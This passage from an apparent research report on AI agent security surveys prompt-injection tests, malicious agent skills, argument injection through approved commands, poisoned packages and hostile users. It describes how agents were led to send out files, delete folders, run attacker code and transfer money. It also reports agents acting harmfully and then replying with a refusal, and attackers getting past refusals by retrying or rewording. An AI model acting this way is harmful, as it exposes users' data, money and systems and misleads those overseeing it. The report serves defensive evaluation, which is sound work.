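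The researchers then replayed the 43 attacks on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and the other four carried out none. This suggests most of the hidden injections now on GitHub would fail against a good model. But the search could not count attacks written in plain view, and some attacks contain no instruction that looks hostile.

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated one of these attacks for 0din, Mozilla's AI security programme. They made a repository (a project's shared folder of code and documentation) and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The attack then went as follows.

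1. The agent read the set-up notes, installed the packages they listed and tried to use the program.
2. The program stopped with an error message, which said that the user had to initialise it first and gave the command for doing so.
3. The agent ran that command, as most programmers would.
4. The command started a script that looked up a setting in a DNS record and ran whatever text it found there.

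DNS is the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, and its records can also hold short pieces of text. The attacker controlled this record, and its text was a command that connected the developer's computer to the attacker's server. This gave the attacker a shell with all the developer's rights, including access to any passwords and keys in the environment. The developer's screen showed two lines reporting an ordinary, successful set-up.

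The harmful command, or payload, was never in the repository, so a scan of the files could not find it. The attacker could also replace it at any time by editing the DNS record. Hall and Engelbrecht also claim that every file would pass review. That seems too strong, because a careful reviewer might well have objected to the line in the script that openly ran text fetched from the internet. They report a successful demonstration but no success rate.

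In this case, the agent did what the developer asked, and the attack was part of that task. A developer who followed the notes by hand could also have been caught, but would at least have had a chance to open the script first. Willison (2026) worries about a similar attack, in which a package's instructions for running its tests include a step to download a malicious helper program. He isn't sure that any classifier could stop it, because installing a helper before testing is normal.

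An attack's success also depends on what the developer asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned repositories, compared different kinds of task on four combinations of agent and model. In all four, attacks succeeded most often when the developer asked the agent to run the project's tests. Agents also warned the developer least often during these tasks. Testing a project involves running its code, so an attacker's command may not stand out. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted these attacks best, and Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worst.

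### What consumers' and employees' agents read

A consumer's agent may never see a repository, but if it reads email, anyone who has its owner's address can send it text. In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a reporter tested this on himself. He installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with some fake files and a throwaway Gmail account. Every five minutes the agent summarised any unread mail, using a small version of the Qwen3 model running on his PC.

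He then emailed the agent from an address it didn't know and asked for bank details. About a minute later it replied with a fake bank statement attached, though he had not told it which file to choose or how to reply. Another email got it to delete the whole documents folder, on the pretext of hiding a birthday surprise, and a third got it to download and run a script.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was just as compliant, but GPT-5 nano asked for confirmation before finishing the tasks. Two of Google's Gemini Flash models refused to delete files or run scripts without confirmation, although both searched for the financial documents.

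The test was informal and used small, cheap models, so the results are weak evidence about the larger models that paid assistants use. They are more relevant to hobbyists. An agent that checks email every five minutes runs 288 times a day, and the reporter chose cheap models because he thought people would want them for repeated tasks.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw more systematically and with larger models. They ran it on a virtual machine with working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Their 169 attacks had goals such as forwarding a summary of private mail, switching off the firewall or transferring the cryptocurrency. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

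Across five models, the overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate varied much more between routes than between models.

| Where the agent met the attack | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a code repository or package | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Document on the computer | 50 | 0% | 50% |
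| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 20% |

Every group-chat attack succeeded on every model, including the stronger ones, because OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model under the same label as the owner's instructions. The contents of emails and documents arrived under the label for tool results. The attack worked even from an account that had no permission to message the agent privately.

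This also makes the overall rates hard to interpret. Of the 169 attacks, 18 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 of those were in group chats. Including more group-chat attacks would have raised every model's total. For a family that uses its agent only for email, the 2% to 20% range is more relevant than the total. A family with the agent in its group chat faces a much greater risk. The repository figures come from only four attacks, which are enough to signal a risk but too few to estimate its size.

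In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, WhatsApp and PayPal. Agents were considerably easier to attack through mail, chat and calendars than through payment, shopping and travel services. Agents may be more cautious when money is directly involved.

An attack can be spread across several apps. In one test, an email asked the agent to update an emergency contact, a Slack message asked it to pay a deposit to the emergency contact, and a calendar note told it to work through the to-do list. Each message looked harmless, but together they led the agent to send money to the attacker. A filter that checked each message separately could easily miss this.

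Employees' agents read the same kinds of material, as well as company records. Chen and colleagues also forged an email thread in which the user seemed to approve releasing confidential customer data, and the agent sent the data out. Forged approvals may be especially effective in offices, where people often give permission by email.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most encouraging test result. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tried 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios on Claude Code and Codex, ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or fraud.

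The tested settings included Anthropic's Auto mode, in which an action classifier replaces permission prompts; Auto-review, the closest equivalent in Codex; and Full Access, Codex's bypass mode. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Models and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
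| The same three models, bypass mode | About 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The Claude models did almost as well in bypass mode, so most of their success in this test seems to come from the models themselves. The test can't show how much auto mode adds, because the three models would have had about a one in seven chance of a perfect score even if auto mode had made no difference. In Codex, Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that worked with Full Access.

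Anthropic commissioned and published this evaluation, and it sells the products that did best. However, Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which makes it less likely that Anthropic tuned its models to pass.

A bigger limitation is that Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. A determined attacker would adapt them to the target model, but nobody did this for the newer Claude models or GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also hard to know whether attacks developed on one Claude model work better or worse on its successors than on a competitor's model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly urges caution about comparing models, because the attacker in its own injection test had trained against Claude models.

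Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own simple link and did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions, so consumers who use those extensions might be better protected than the tested agents were. The Codex figures may be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### What a perfect score can prove

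As with Goel's ten clean runs, a perfect score leaves room for a true success rate above zero. In the loss formula, s was the share of attacks that succeed. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − s)^720. To find the upper 95% bound, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − s)^720 = 0.05

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%

If the true attack success rate were above 0.42%, fewer than one test in twenty would end with no successful attacks. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, a useful shortcut for any test in which no attack succeeds.

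However, the 720 attempts were really 72 scenarios repeated ten times. If a model that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the nine repeats add no information, and the calculation should use 72:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1%

The appropriate bound is between 0.42% and 4.1%, depending on how much the model's behaviour varies between runs. Smaller tests give much looser bounds. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 20 trials against Claude Haiku and, using a slightly different formula, gives an interval for the success rate that reaches 16.1%.

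These bounds are the highest rates that fit the data reasonably well, and the true rates could be far lower. They apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test, and repeating those attacks would not show how a model responds to methods the test left out.

For one developer, even the less favourable bound may be tolerable. Someone who faces two attacks a year would expect one to succeed about every 120 years at 0.42%, or every 12 years at 4.1%. The difference matters much more to a company with millions of customers. In the earlier invented example, 5,000,000 consumers faced 500,000 attacks a year, which would compromise 2,100 agents a year at 0.42% and 20,500 at 4.1%. With losses of $400 each, the total would be $840,000 or $8.2 million. The test result is consistent with either outcome, and also with no compromises at all.

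That example assumed a success rate of one in a thousand. A tester would need to see about 3,000 independent attacks fail in a row to support even that figure.

An attacker can try an injection many times, for example by sending several emails. The Decoder reports that in a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. That was the lowest success rate for any model in the comparison, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

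Nobody knows how many attacks reach consumers. The GitHub search gives a rate for one public site, and Nakibly and Babo cite an earlier study that found roughly 13 injections per million web pages, many of them meant to disrupt AI systems or protect content rather than to steal anything. Private mailboxes are much harder to survey. Injections could be more common there than on the public web, because bulk email is cheap to send and an attacker can target people who are likely to use an agent.

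### Do other tests agree?

Attacks generally succeeded much more often in tests of older or smaller models. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average success rate of 19.6% across a range of models, including 41.9% for a lightweight Gemini model and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), standard injections succeeded 23.3% of the time on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues refined their attacks for each malicious goal and report success rates of at least 25% for Claude Code, the most robust agent they tested, and 55.7% for agents built with Google's development kit.

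These results don't contradict the perfect score, because the newer Claude models may be better. The studies also used different attacks and different definitions of success, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

Some agents that appear safe also complete fewer of their tasks. Claude Code completed only 36.7% of its tasks in the *AutoRedClaw* test, while Codex completed 70.0%. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of its tasks without an attack and 52.6% with one. An injection that steals nothing can therefore still stop an agent from doing its job.

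Two demonstrations are more awkward for Anthropic because they involve auto mode. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which an agent checking a software library for security problems is made to run an attacker's code. The injected text is spread through the library's source code. The attack worked on Codex in Auto-review mode with GPT-5.5, and on Claude Code in auto mode with several models, including Sonnet 5, which had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test. A proof of concept can't show how often an attack would succeed, but this one shows that at least one kind of injection can succeed against Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

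In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run his code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He ran each of three variants five times. Rehberger says Anthropic replied that auto mode was a convenience feature and that its classifier did not guarantee security.

Willison (2026) accepts a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. He calls it a "confused environment attack". The 0din attack is similar in that an agent did harm by solving an ordinary problem in an environment that an attacker had prepared. A model could therefore resist almost all hostile instructions and still be vulnerable to these attacks. The distinction matters to people who design tests, but the harm to the victim is the same.

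There is less evidence about consumer products. The test with live Gmail and chat accounts comes closest to what a household agent does, but it used OpenClaw. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) explains that researchers often use OpenClaw because comparable commercial assistants run only inside their makers' services and give outsiders no way to test them automatically. OpenClaw is an imperfect substitute because its failure in group chats came from how it labels messages, and Muse or Dots may label them differently.

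Consumers will nevertheless soon depend on some of these defences. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The figures Anthropic has published cover only Claude Code. Some of the Trajectory Labs scenarios involved browsing, which consumers' agents also do, but the results don't give a success rate for an agent that reads a family's email and group chats.

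## How do attackers get in through add-ons, installers and exposed services?

Without waiting for an agent to read their instructions, attackers can publish an add-on, imitate an installer, connect to an agent whose owner left it open to outsiders, exploit a flaw in the agent's software, or run malware that uses permissions the agent already has. Even a model that ignores every instruction in a stranger's email offers little protection against most of these attacks, because the attacker's code may run without the model assessing it.

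### A skill is both code and instructions

The main file of a skill, SKILL.md, contains a short description and written instructions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in which an agent uses a skill. The agent reads the description when a session starts, adds the instructions to the conversation when the user's request matches the description, and runs the skill's scripts when the instructions call for them. An attacker can put harmful content in the scripts, the instructions, or both.

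Guo and colleagues give an example of each of the first two. A skill called math-calculator contained a script that gave an attacker a shell on the user's computer. The script did what an older malicious Python package had done, with only the attacker's address changed. The instructions in another skill, google-workspace, told the agent to download and run another program before starting work.

The third kind is the hardest to spot. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations whose instructions required the agent to run a backup script on every finished file. The script sent the file to an outside server. A reviewer who checked only the instructions or only the script might have approved the skill, because making a backup is reasonable and many legitimate scripts upload files.

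Unit 42 points out that an installed skill has the same authority as the agent, so a malicious skill can use the agent's files, shell and signed-in accounts.

An MCP server carries a similar risk. If it runs on the user's computer, it normally has the rights of the user's account. If it runs elsewhere, its operator receives whatever the agent sends and can change what the server does after the user has approved it. In both cases, the server's tool descriptions and results enter the model's conversation, so a dishonest operator can put instructions in them.

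So far, malicious skills have mainly threatened people who install add-ons from public collections. These are more often developers and enthusiasts than average Muse customers. Because skills now follow a shared standard, the same malicious skill could also reach consumers through a more polished product. An employer can limit which skills its staff install, but only on agents it knows about.

### How many malicious skills are there?

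Most of the counts concern ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of skills. In early 2026, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

The security company Koi (2026) audited ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw bot and on February 1 disclosed a large campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi kept scanning as the collection grew. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) combined an automated scan with manual confirmation. Its count of 76 confirmed cases could be too high because it includes copies of the same skill, or too low because reviewers did not have time to check everything the scanner flagged. Zhao and colleagues, who attribute this count to the security company Snyk, later examined a much larger collection. They used their own scanner to find candidates, then tested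 and reviewed them before counting any as malicious.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first report | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984, some from another site | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The last row is the best estimate, since it combines the largest sample with a check on each candidate. It doesn't prove that ClawHub became safer after February, because the methods differ. A snapshot also misses any skills that ClawHub had already removed.

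Other published figures are much higher. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5, including 677 to a single account. That is more than Koi had found eleven days later, perhaps because Antiy counted copies or deleted skills. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's estimate that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. Those figures imply a collection of only about 4,000 skills, whereas Koi found its 824 among more than 10,700.

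Duplicates explain part of the confusion over how many malicious skills exist. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sites and found that 81% came from two accounts. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed the duplicates in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, which left only 193 skills, and they could confirm malicious intent in 148. Each copy gives someone browsing ClawHub another chance to install the malware, but 148 is a better guide to how many different attacks exist.

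These shares don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because most downloads go to a minority of skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the most popular tenth received about 47% of downloads. Popularity isn't a safe guide either, since the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their skills' download counts and ratings to appear above the real skills. Users also can't rely much on other people's opinions, because about 78% of the skills had no stars and no comments.

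### Warnings on nearly half of all skills

ClawHub runs automated scanners and publishes their results. One of them, NVIDIA's skillspector, warned against installing 45.8% of the skills whose reports Yang and colleagues obtained. If about 1% of skills are malicious, at most about one in fifty of these warnings is for a malicious skill. Some of the others may identify real weaknesses in skills that aren't malicious. But users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

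The scanners are also inconsistent. Xiong and Zhang found that three of them gave different results for 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Scanners miss attacks too. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven collections. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three collections that already claimed to run security checks.

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 1,477 labelled skills. The best, a community tool called skill-vetter running on the Qwen3.6 model, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Those rates sound good, but harmless skills are far more common. Applied to Zhao and colleagues' collection, they would give:

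627 × 0.93 ≈ 583 malicious skills caught

65,530 × 0.063 ≈ 4,128 harmless skills flagged

About seven in eight warnings would be false, and 44 malicious skills would get through. This assumes that every skill outside the 627 is harmless and that the scanner does as well on ClawHub as it did in the test.

Yang and colleagues found that false alarms often arose because a scanner flagged a skill's access to a password without checking whether the skill needed it. A developer can open the flagged skill and judge whether that access makes sense, but most consumers couldn't.

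### Flaws left by honest authors

A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. Li, Guo and colleagues screened all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). After reviewing the flagged cases by hand, they confirmed 315 in which a skill could run text supplied by the agent as a command or as code.

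One example is a travel skill that needs the name of a city. The agent takes the name from a web page and puts it into the command that starts the skill. An attacker who controls the page can write text in the destination field that the computer will treat as a second command, which the skill's author did not anticipate.

Li and colleagues exploited 21 of the 22 flaws of this kind that they reproduced in a sandbox. They then gave a live agent 200 flagged skills and content containing an attack. The attacker's command ran in 48.5% of cases, but it reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. In nearly all the other cases where the command ran, the agent's own shell ran it while preparing to start the skill. Repairing the skill would not have helped in those cases, so the researchers recommend that agents stop passing such inputs through a shell.

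The 48.5% applies to skills that a scanner had already flagged, so it isn't the risk from a typical skill. The study also shows that simple security alerts can mislead. Half of the skills whose outside software the researchers could identify used a version with a known vulnerability, but the agent's input could reach the vulnerable part in only 3.0% of those.

This route can affect all three groups, since the attacker needs only a flawed skill and some content for the agent to read. A developer might be able to fix the skill, but employees and consumers mostly depend on whoever maintains the agent.

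### Fake installers and pasted commands

The ClawHavoc attackers mostly tricked victims into installing the malware themselves. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of Koi's first 341 malicious skills listed a fake prerequisite, which installed a program called Atomic Stealer on Macs. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the campaign's malware for Macs and Windows collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, keys for AI services and the keys programmers use to log in to servers. The same program could therefore steal a consumer's savings or give attackers a developer's access to a company's systems.

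CyberInsider describes this as a ClickFix campaign. In a ClickFix attack, a page shows the user a problem or set-up step and a command that supposedly deals with it. When the user pastes the command into a terminal, it downloads the malware. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, because the user runs the malware with their own permissions.

Some of these lures imitate agent products. The google-workspace skill required a program called openclaw-agent, which sounds like part of OpenClaw, and supplied it in a password-protected archive. A password can stop a scanner from inspecting the archive, even if the attacker prints it beside the link. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite, often with a similar name. *SKILLLITE* also mentions a case that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, described in June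 2026. A skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked both developers and their agents into running malicious installation steps.

A sandbox or an action classifier may stop a malicious command that the agent runs, but none of the agent's controls apply if the user pastes the command into their own terminal, because it then runs outside the agent.

Developers are used to pasting commands into a terminal because many legitimate tools install this way, and that habit may make them careless. Consumers are less used to it but usually can't tell a genuine command from a malicious one. People whose agent runs entirely in the vendor's cloud rarely have any reason to open a terminal, so a page that tells them to open one to set up or repair their agent is suspicious whatever the command looks like.

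### Agents left open to the internet

An attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone if an agent's control page lets strangers in. Counts of exposed OpenClaw installations in February 2026 ranged from 954 to 31,674, the higher figure coming from Bitsight. Scans can differ this much because some count every address where OpenClaw responds, including those that show a login page, while others count only those that let a stranger in.

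Exposed gateways mainly affect people who host their own agents. Someone who wants to reach OpenClaw while travelling may put it on a rented server, where a wrong setting can expose it to the internet. On a home network, the router usually blocks incoming connections unless the owner has changed its settings. Customers of Muse or Dots have no gateway of their own to misconfigure. An employee who installs OpenClaw without approval may also expose company systems.

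### When an approved command isn't safe

Many agents run certain commands, such as those that list files or search text, without asking the user. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published in October 2025, shows why this is risky. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's computer.

A command usually has a name followed by arguments, which tell it what to work on and how. Some arguments make an apparently harmless command start another program or write a file. If the agent checks only the name, an attacker can add such an argument and get an approved command to do something nobody approved. Security engineers call this argument injection. Trail of Bits demonstrated it on three popular agent products, which it did not name:

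1. The first product let the agent run a project's tests without approval. The test command had an option to run the tests through another program, and the testers chose a shell, which then downloaded and ran their code.
2. The second product blocked the best-known dangerous options. The testers used a command for viewing a project's history to write a file, and then a text-search command to run it. Both commands were on the approved list.
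3. The third product gave the model a search tool instead of a list of commands. The testers asked it to search for a phrase that looked like an option. The search program read the phrase as an option and ran a file they had created earlier.

A standard marker for the end of a program's options would have prevented the third attack. The first two are harder to prevent, because common commands have hundreds of options and developers rely on many of them. Trail of Bits considers lists of safe commands fundamentally flawed unless they are used with a sandbox.

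The testers typed their instructions directly to the agents. They say the same instructions would work in a code comment or a public repository, but an attacker would first have to get the agent to follow them, as in any indirect prompt injection. The demonstrations therefore show what happens after an agent accepts malicious instructions, and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

The first two products were command-line agents, so developers are the group most clearly affected. A consumer product with a hidden list of approved commands could have the same flaw. A developer's skill in reading commands would not help much against this flaw, because the agent never shows a permission prompt for a command it classifies as safe.

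### Two penetration tests

In 2025, IBM researchers ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on two proprietary agents and found a similar flaw in one of them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes both tests.

The first agent helped programmers fix bugs on GitHub. When a project's owner put a certain label on a bug report, the agent read the report, examined a copy of the code and proposed a repair. The testers filed reports with invented error messages that didn't match the code. The agent often believed the messages, and the testers could also tell it to change its copy of the code to fit them. This could lead it to recommend a harmful repair.

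The testers also got the agent to run their commands. Its developers had built the list of approved commands from those the agent often used in benchmark tests, and two of these could start other programs. The testers used these two commands to get a shell on the system that hosted the agent. From there, they could reach storage that held copies of other projects using the service.

The testers could hide their instructions in a report so that the owner saw only an ordinary report. The agent's developers had argued that a user who labelled a report was consenting to anything the agent did with it, but even an expert can't meaningfully consent to instructions that the page doesn't show.

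The second product was a platform on which customers could build their own agents. When the testers asked for code to connect the platform to an outside computer, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. A debugging screen also let customers run code without using the model. The system did not limit outgoing connections, and some files remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's data. The attacker would be a paying customer, and the victims could include employees or consumers who had done nothing wrong.

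IBM does not report retesting either product. To see whether agents had become safer, the researchers reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026. They found more layers of defence, including lists of permitted users and tools, optional sandboxes and malware scans for skills. But the agent was still unsandboxed by default and could reach its own code and settings, so a hidden instruction could, in theory, make it switch off its protections. The review suggests some progress in agent design, but it can't show whether the two products from 2025 are safer now.

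### Malware that borrows an agent's rights

On September 21, 2026, Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. To exploit it, an attacker must already have malware on the computer. *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the flaw a "zero-day", the usual term for one that becomes public before the vendor has released a fix.

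The attack exploited the app's speech-to-text feature. An undocumented setting chose the transcription server, and any program running under the user's account could change it. If malware pointed the setting at the attacker's server, the app would send the attacker the secret token that controlled the user's agent.

According to Columbus, the malware needed no special permissions from macOS, which normally asks the owner before an app can use sensitive data such as messages or calendars. The owner had already given Muse some of these permissions, and anyone with the token could use the agent's access. In his demonstration, Wardle used an infected Mac to get the location of an iPhone linked to the agent and start a Bluetooth scan on the phone.

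Meta replied that this was a local privilege escalation, in which a program already on the computer could gain extra rights, rather than a remote exploit. It removed the setting from the public version within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. The flaw was in the Mac app and did not bypass the protections around Muse's cloud machines.

Meta's description is technically correct, but it may reassure consumers more than it should. Wardle pointed out that a ClickFix page could give an attacker the missing local access by persuading someone to paste a command. That mistake would normally put a consumer's computer and saved passwords at risk. If they had a vulnerable agent installed, they could also lose control of everything connected to the agent.

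These reports contain no evidence that criminals used the flaw, but malware had already used developers' agents in a similar way a year earlier.

### Poisoned packages

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build and test software. The packages contained a script that ran during installation and looked for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI on the computer, it started the agent in bypass mode and asked it to help with the search.

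The script could already run commands, so the agents were not how the attackers got in. But the agents gave the malware a flexible search tool that was already installed and signed in. Security software might also be less likely to flag a coding agent that reads hundreds of files than an unknown program that does the same. This method depended on the victims being developers, because few other people had a command-line agent in 2025.

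In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of the command-line package for Cline, a coding agent. The package also installed OpenClaw, a second agent with broad access to the user's computer. OpenClaw isn't malware, so a virus scanner might not flag it, and users might not notice an agent they had never chosen or configured.

Both cases began with packages that developers had reason to trust and that a cautious user could have installed from the official source. Checking that an installer is genuine protects people from imitations, but not from an attacker who can publish under the real name.

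Attacks can also spread faster among developers than among consumers. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 visitors to a fake installer page pastes its command. The attacker would need two million visitors to infect 10,000 consumers, and search engines and browsers may block the page long before then. If 10,000 developers install a package's updates automatically, an attacker with one stolen publishing password, as in the Axios incident, could reach them all within hours. Some of those developers will have publishing passwords of their own, which the attacker could steal and use to infect the people who install their software, including consumers who have never used an agent.

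## What if the danger comes from the user or from the agent's own mistakes?

An agent can cause serious harm without an outside attacker. Its user may ask for something harmful, or the agent may do something harmful that nobody asked for. A filter that looks for hidden instructions doesn't help in either case, because there are no hidden instructions to find.

### The user as attacker

The manager of a ten-person programming team knows everyone who uses the team's agents, but a company that sells an agent to the public often knows little more about each customer than a name and a payment card. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 would try to use an agent to harm someone else. A team of ten would then have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a product with 5,000,000 users would have about 500 of them.

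How much help those 500 people get depends partly on how often agents refuse. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called ADVCLI. It assumes the attacker is a logged-in user or insider who can run commands only by typing requests to a command-line agent on an employee's workstation. The workstation is part of a small simulated company network with an administration server, a web server and fake passwords.

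The 140 tasks come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use. Some requests state only a harmful goal, and others also name a technique. The longest describe a complete attack in several stages, such as gaining extra privileges and then moving to another computer. After each run, a fixed test checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether a target file was gone.

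The researchers tested 14 combinations of agent and model, with agents including OpenClaw, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. The paper dates from 2025, but its current version includes models released as late as spring 2026. The table gives averages across all 14 combinations.

| Request | Tasks | Agent began to act | Agent achieved the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 40 | 44.5% | 24.5% |
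| Goal and technique | 74 | 71.5% | 46.1% |
| Complete attack | 26 | 40.1% | 18.7% |

In the remaining runs, the agents refused or replied only with text. An agent counts as having begun if it used any tool, even if it only looked in a folder and then refused, so the last column is the better measure of danger.

Success rates varied widely between agents. When the request named a technique, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 achieved the goal in 21.6% of tasks, while OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 62.2%. OpenClaw with DeepSeek also completed 57.7% of the full attacks, far more than any other combination.

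Naming an attack technique nearly doubled the success rate from the 24.5% recorded for plain goals. Luo and colleagues suggest that a named technique gives the agent a plan whose steps often look like ordinary administration. Most consumers don't know any attack techniques, so the 24.5% figure is probably the better guide to what they could achieve. Even the "inexperienced" attacker in the paper can use a command line and follow a tutorial.

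A user who is refused can ask again. On a single try, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 refused 47% of the requests that named a technique. When each request was made five times, it refused all five times on only 26% of them and achieved the harmful goal at least once on 70%. Presenting requests as legitimate work also helped the attacker, raising the success rate of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on these tasks from 21.6% to 50.0%.

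ADVCLI covers only three Linux machines. It leaves out Windows, cloud services, company login systems and the security software that might detect an attack. It also has no comparison group of people attempting the same tasks without an agent, so it can't measure how much an agent adds to what people could already do. The set-up fits an employee who attacks an employer much better than it fits a consumer, who usually owns the computer and has little reason to attack it.

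Chen and colleagues also studied hostile users, in 1,878 tasks across 14 fields. When they stated the harmful goals plainly, almost every agent refused. They then had an automated attacker rework each request until it succeeded against a stand-in agent built with GPT-5.1. The attacker sometimes also planted supporting material in the agent's tools or data. The resulting attacks worked on other agents at rates ranging from 26.9% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 to 59.6% for OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For tasks involving files and the operating system, the range was 22.6% to 84.0%.

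These percentages measure how well proven attacks transfer from one agent to another, so an ordinary user who made up a request would presumably do worse. Chen and colleagues chose severe goals, whereas ADVCLI includes goals that can resemble an administrator's job. That difference may explain why agents refused nearly all of Chen and colleagues' plain requests, despite ADVCLI's 24.5%. Agents in ADVCLI did best at obtaining passwords and other credentials, with an average success rate of 56.8%.

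The harness seems to matter as well as the model. In the file and operating-system tasks, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 83.6% of the time in an agent built with OpenAI's development kit, but 33.7% in OpenClaw. This comparison may make OpenClaw look safer than it is, because the researchers had tuned the attacks on an agent built with OpenAI's kit.

They also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request, so anyone who read only the final message would think the agent had behaved well. This probably happens because these agents issue several tool calls at once, before the model has considered the consequences of each.

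### Unskilled crime and spying at home

Luo and colleagues worry mainly about crime by unskilled people. They argue that agents reduce the need for expert knowledge and custom malware, and they cite reports from 2025 of criminals using agents to automate attacks. This is plausible, but the spread to consumers may change less than it seems, because anyone with a credit card could already subscribe to a coding agent. Consumer products mainly remove the need to learn the terminal, and the people they bring in know the least about what to ask for. With more users, there will probably be many more attempted attacks, but most will be poor.

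Spying by someone who shares the device may be a bigger change, although this claim rests on reasoning rather than data. If a man leaves his laptop unlocked, his partner could ask the agent to summarise "my messages with my sister". The agent can't tell that somebody else is typing, and the owner might make the same request himself, so even a model that refused every harmful request in both benchmarks would answer it.

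The partner could already open the mail program and read the messages, but an agent can search ten years of mail in a few minutes. It may also accept an instruction to send a new summary to another address every evening. Offices reduce this risk with separate accounts and screens that lock automatically, but on a family computer everyone may use the same account.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

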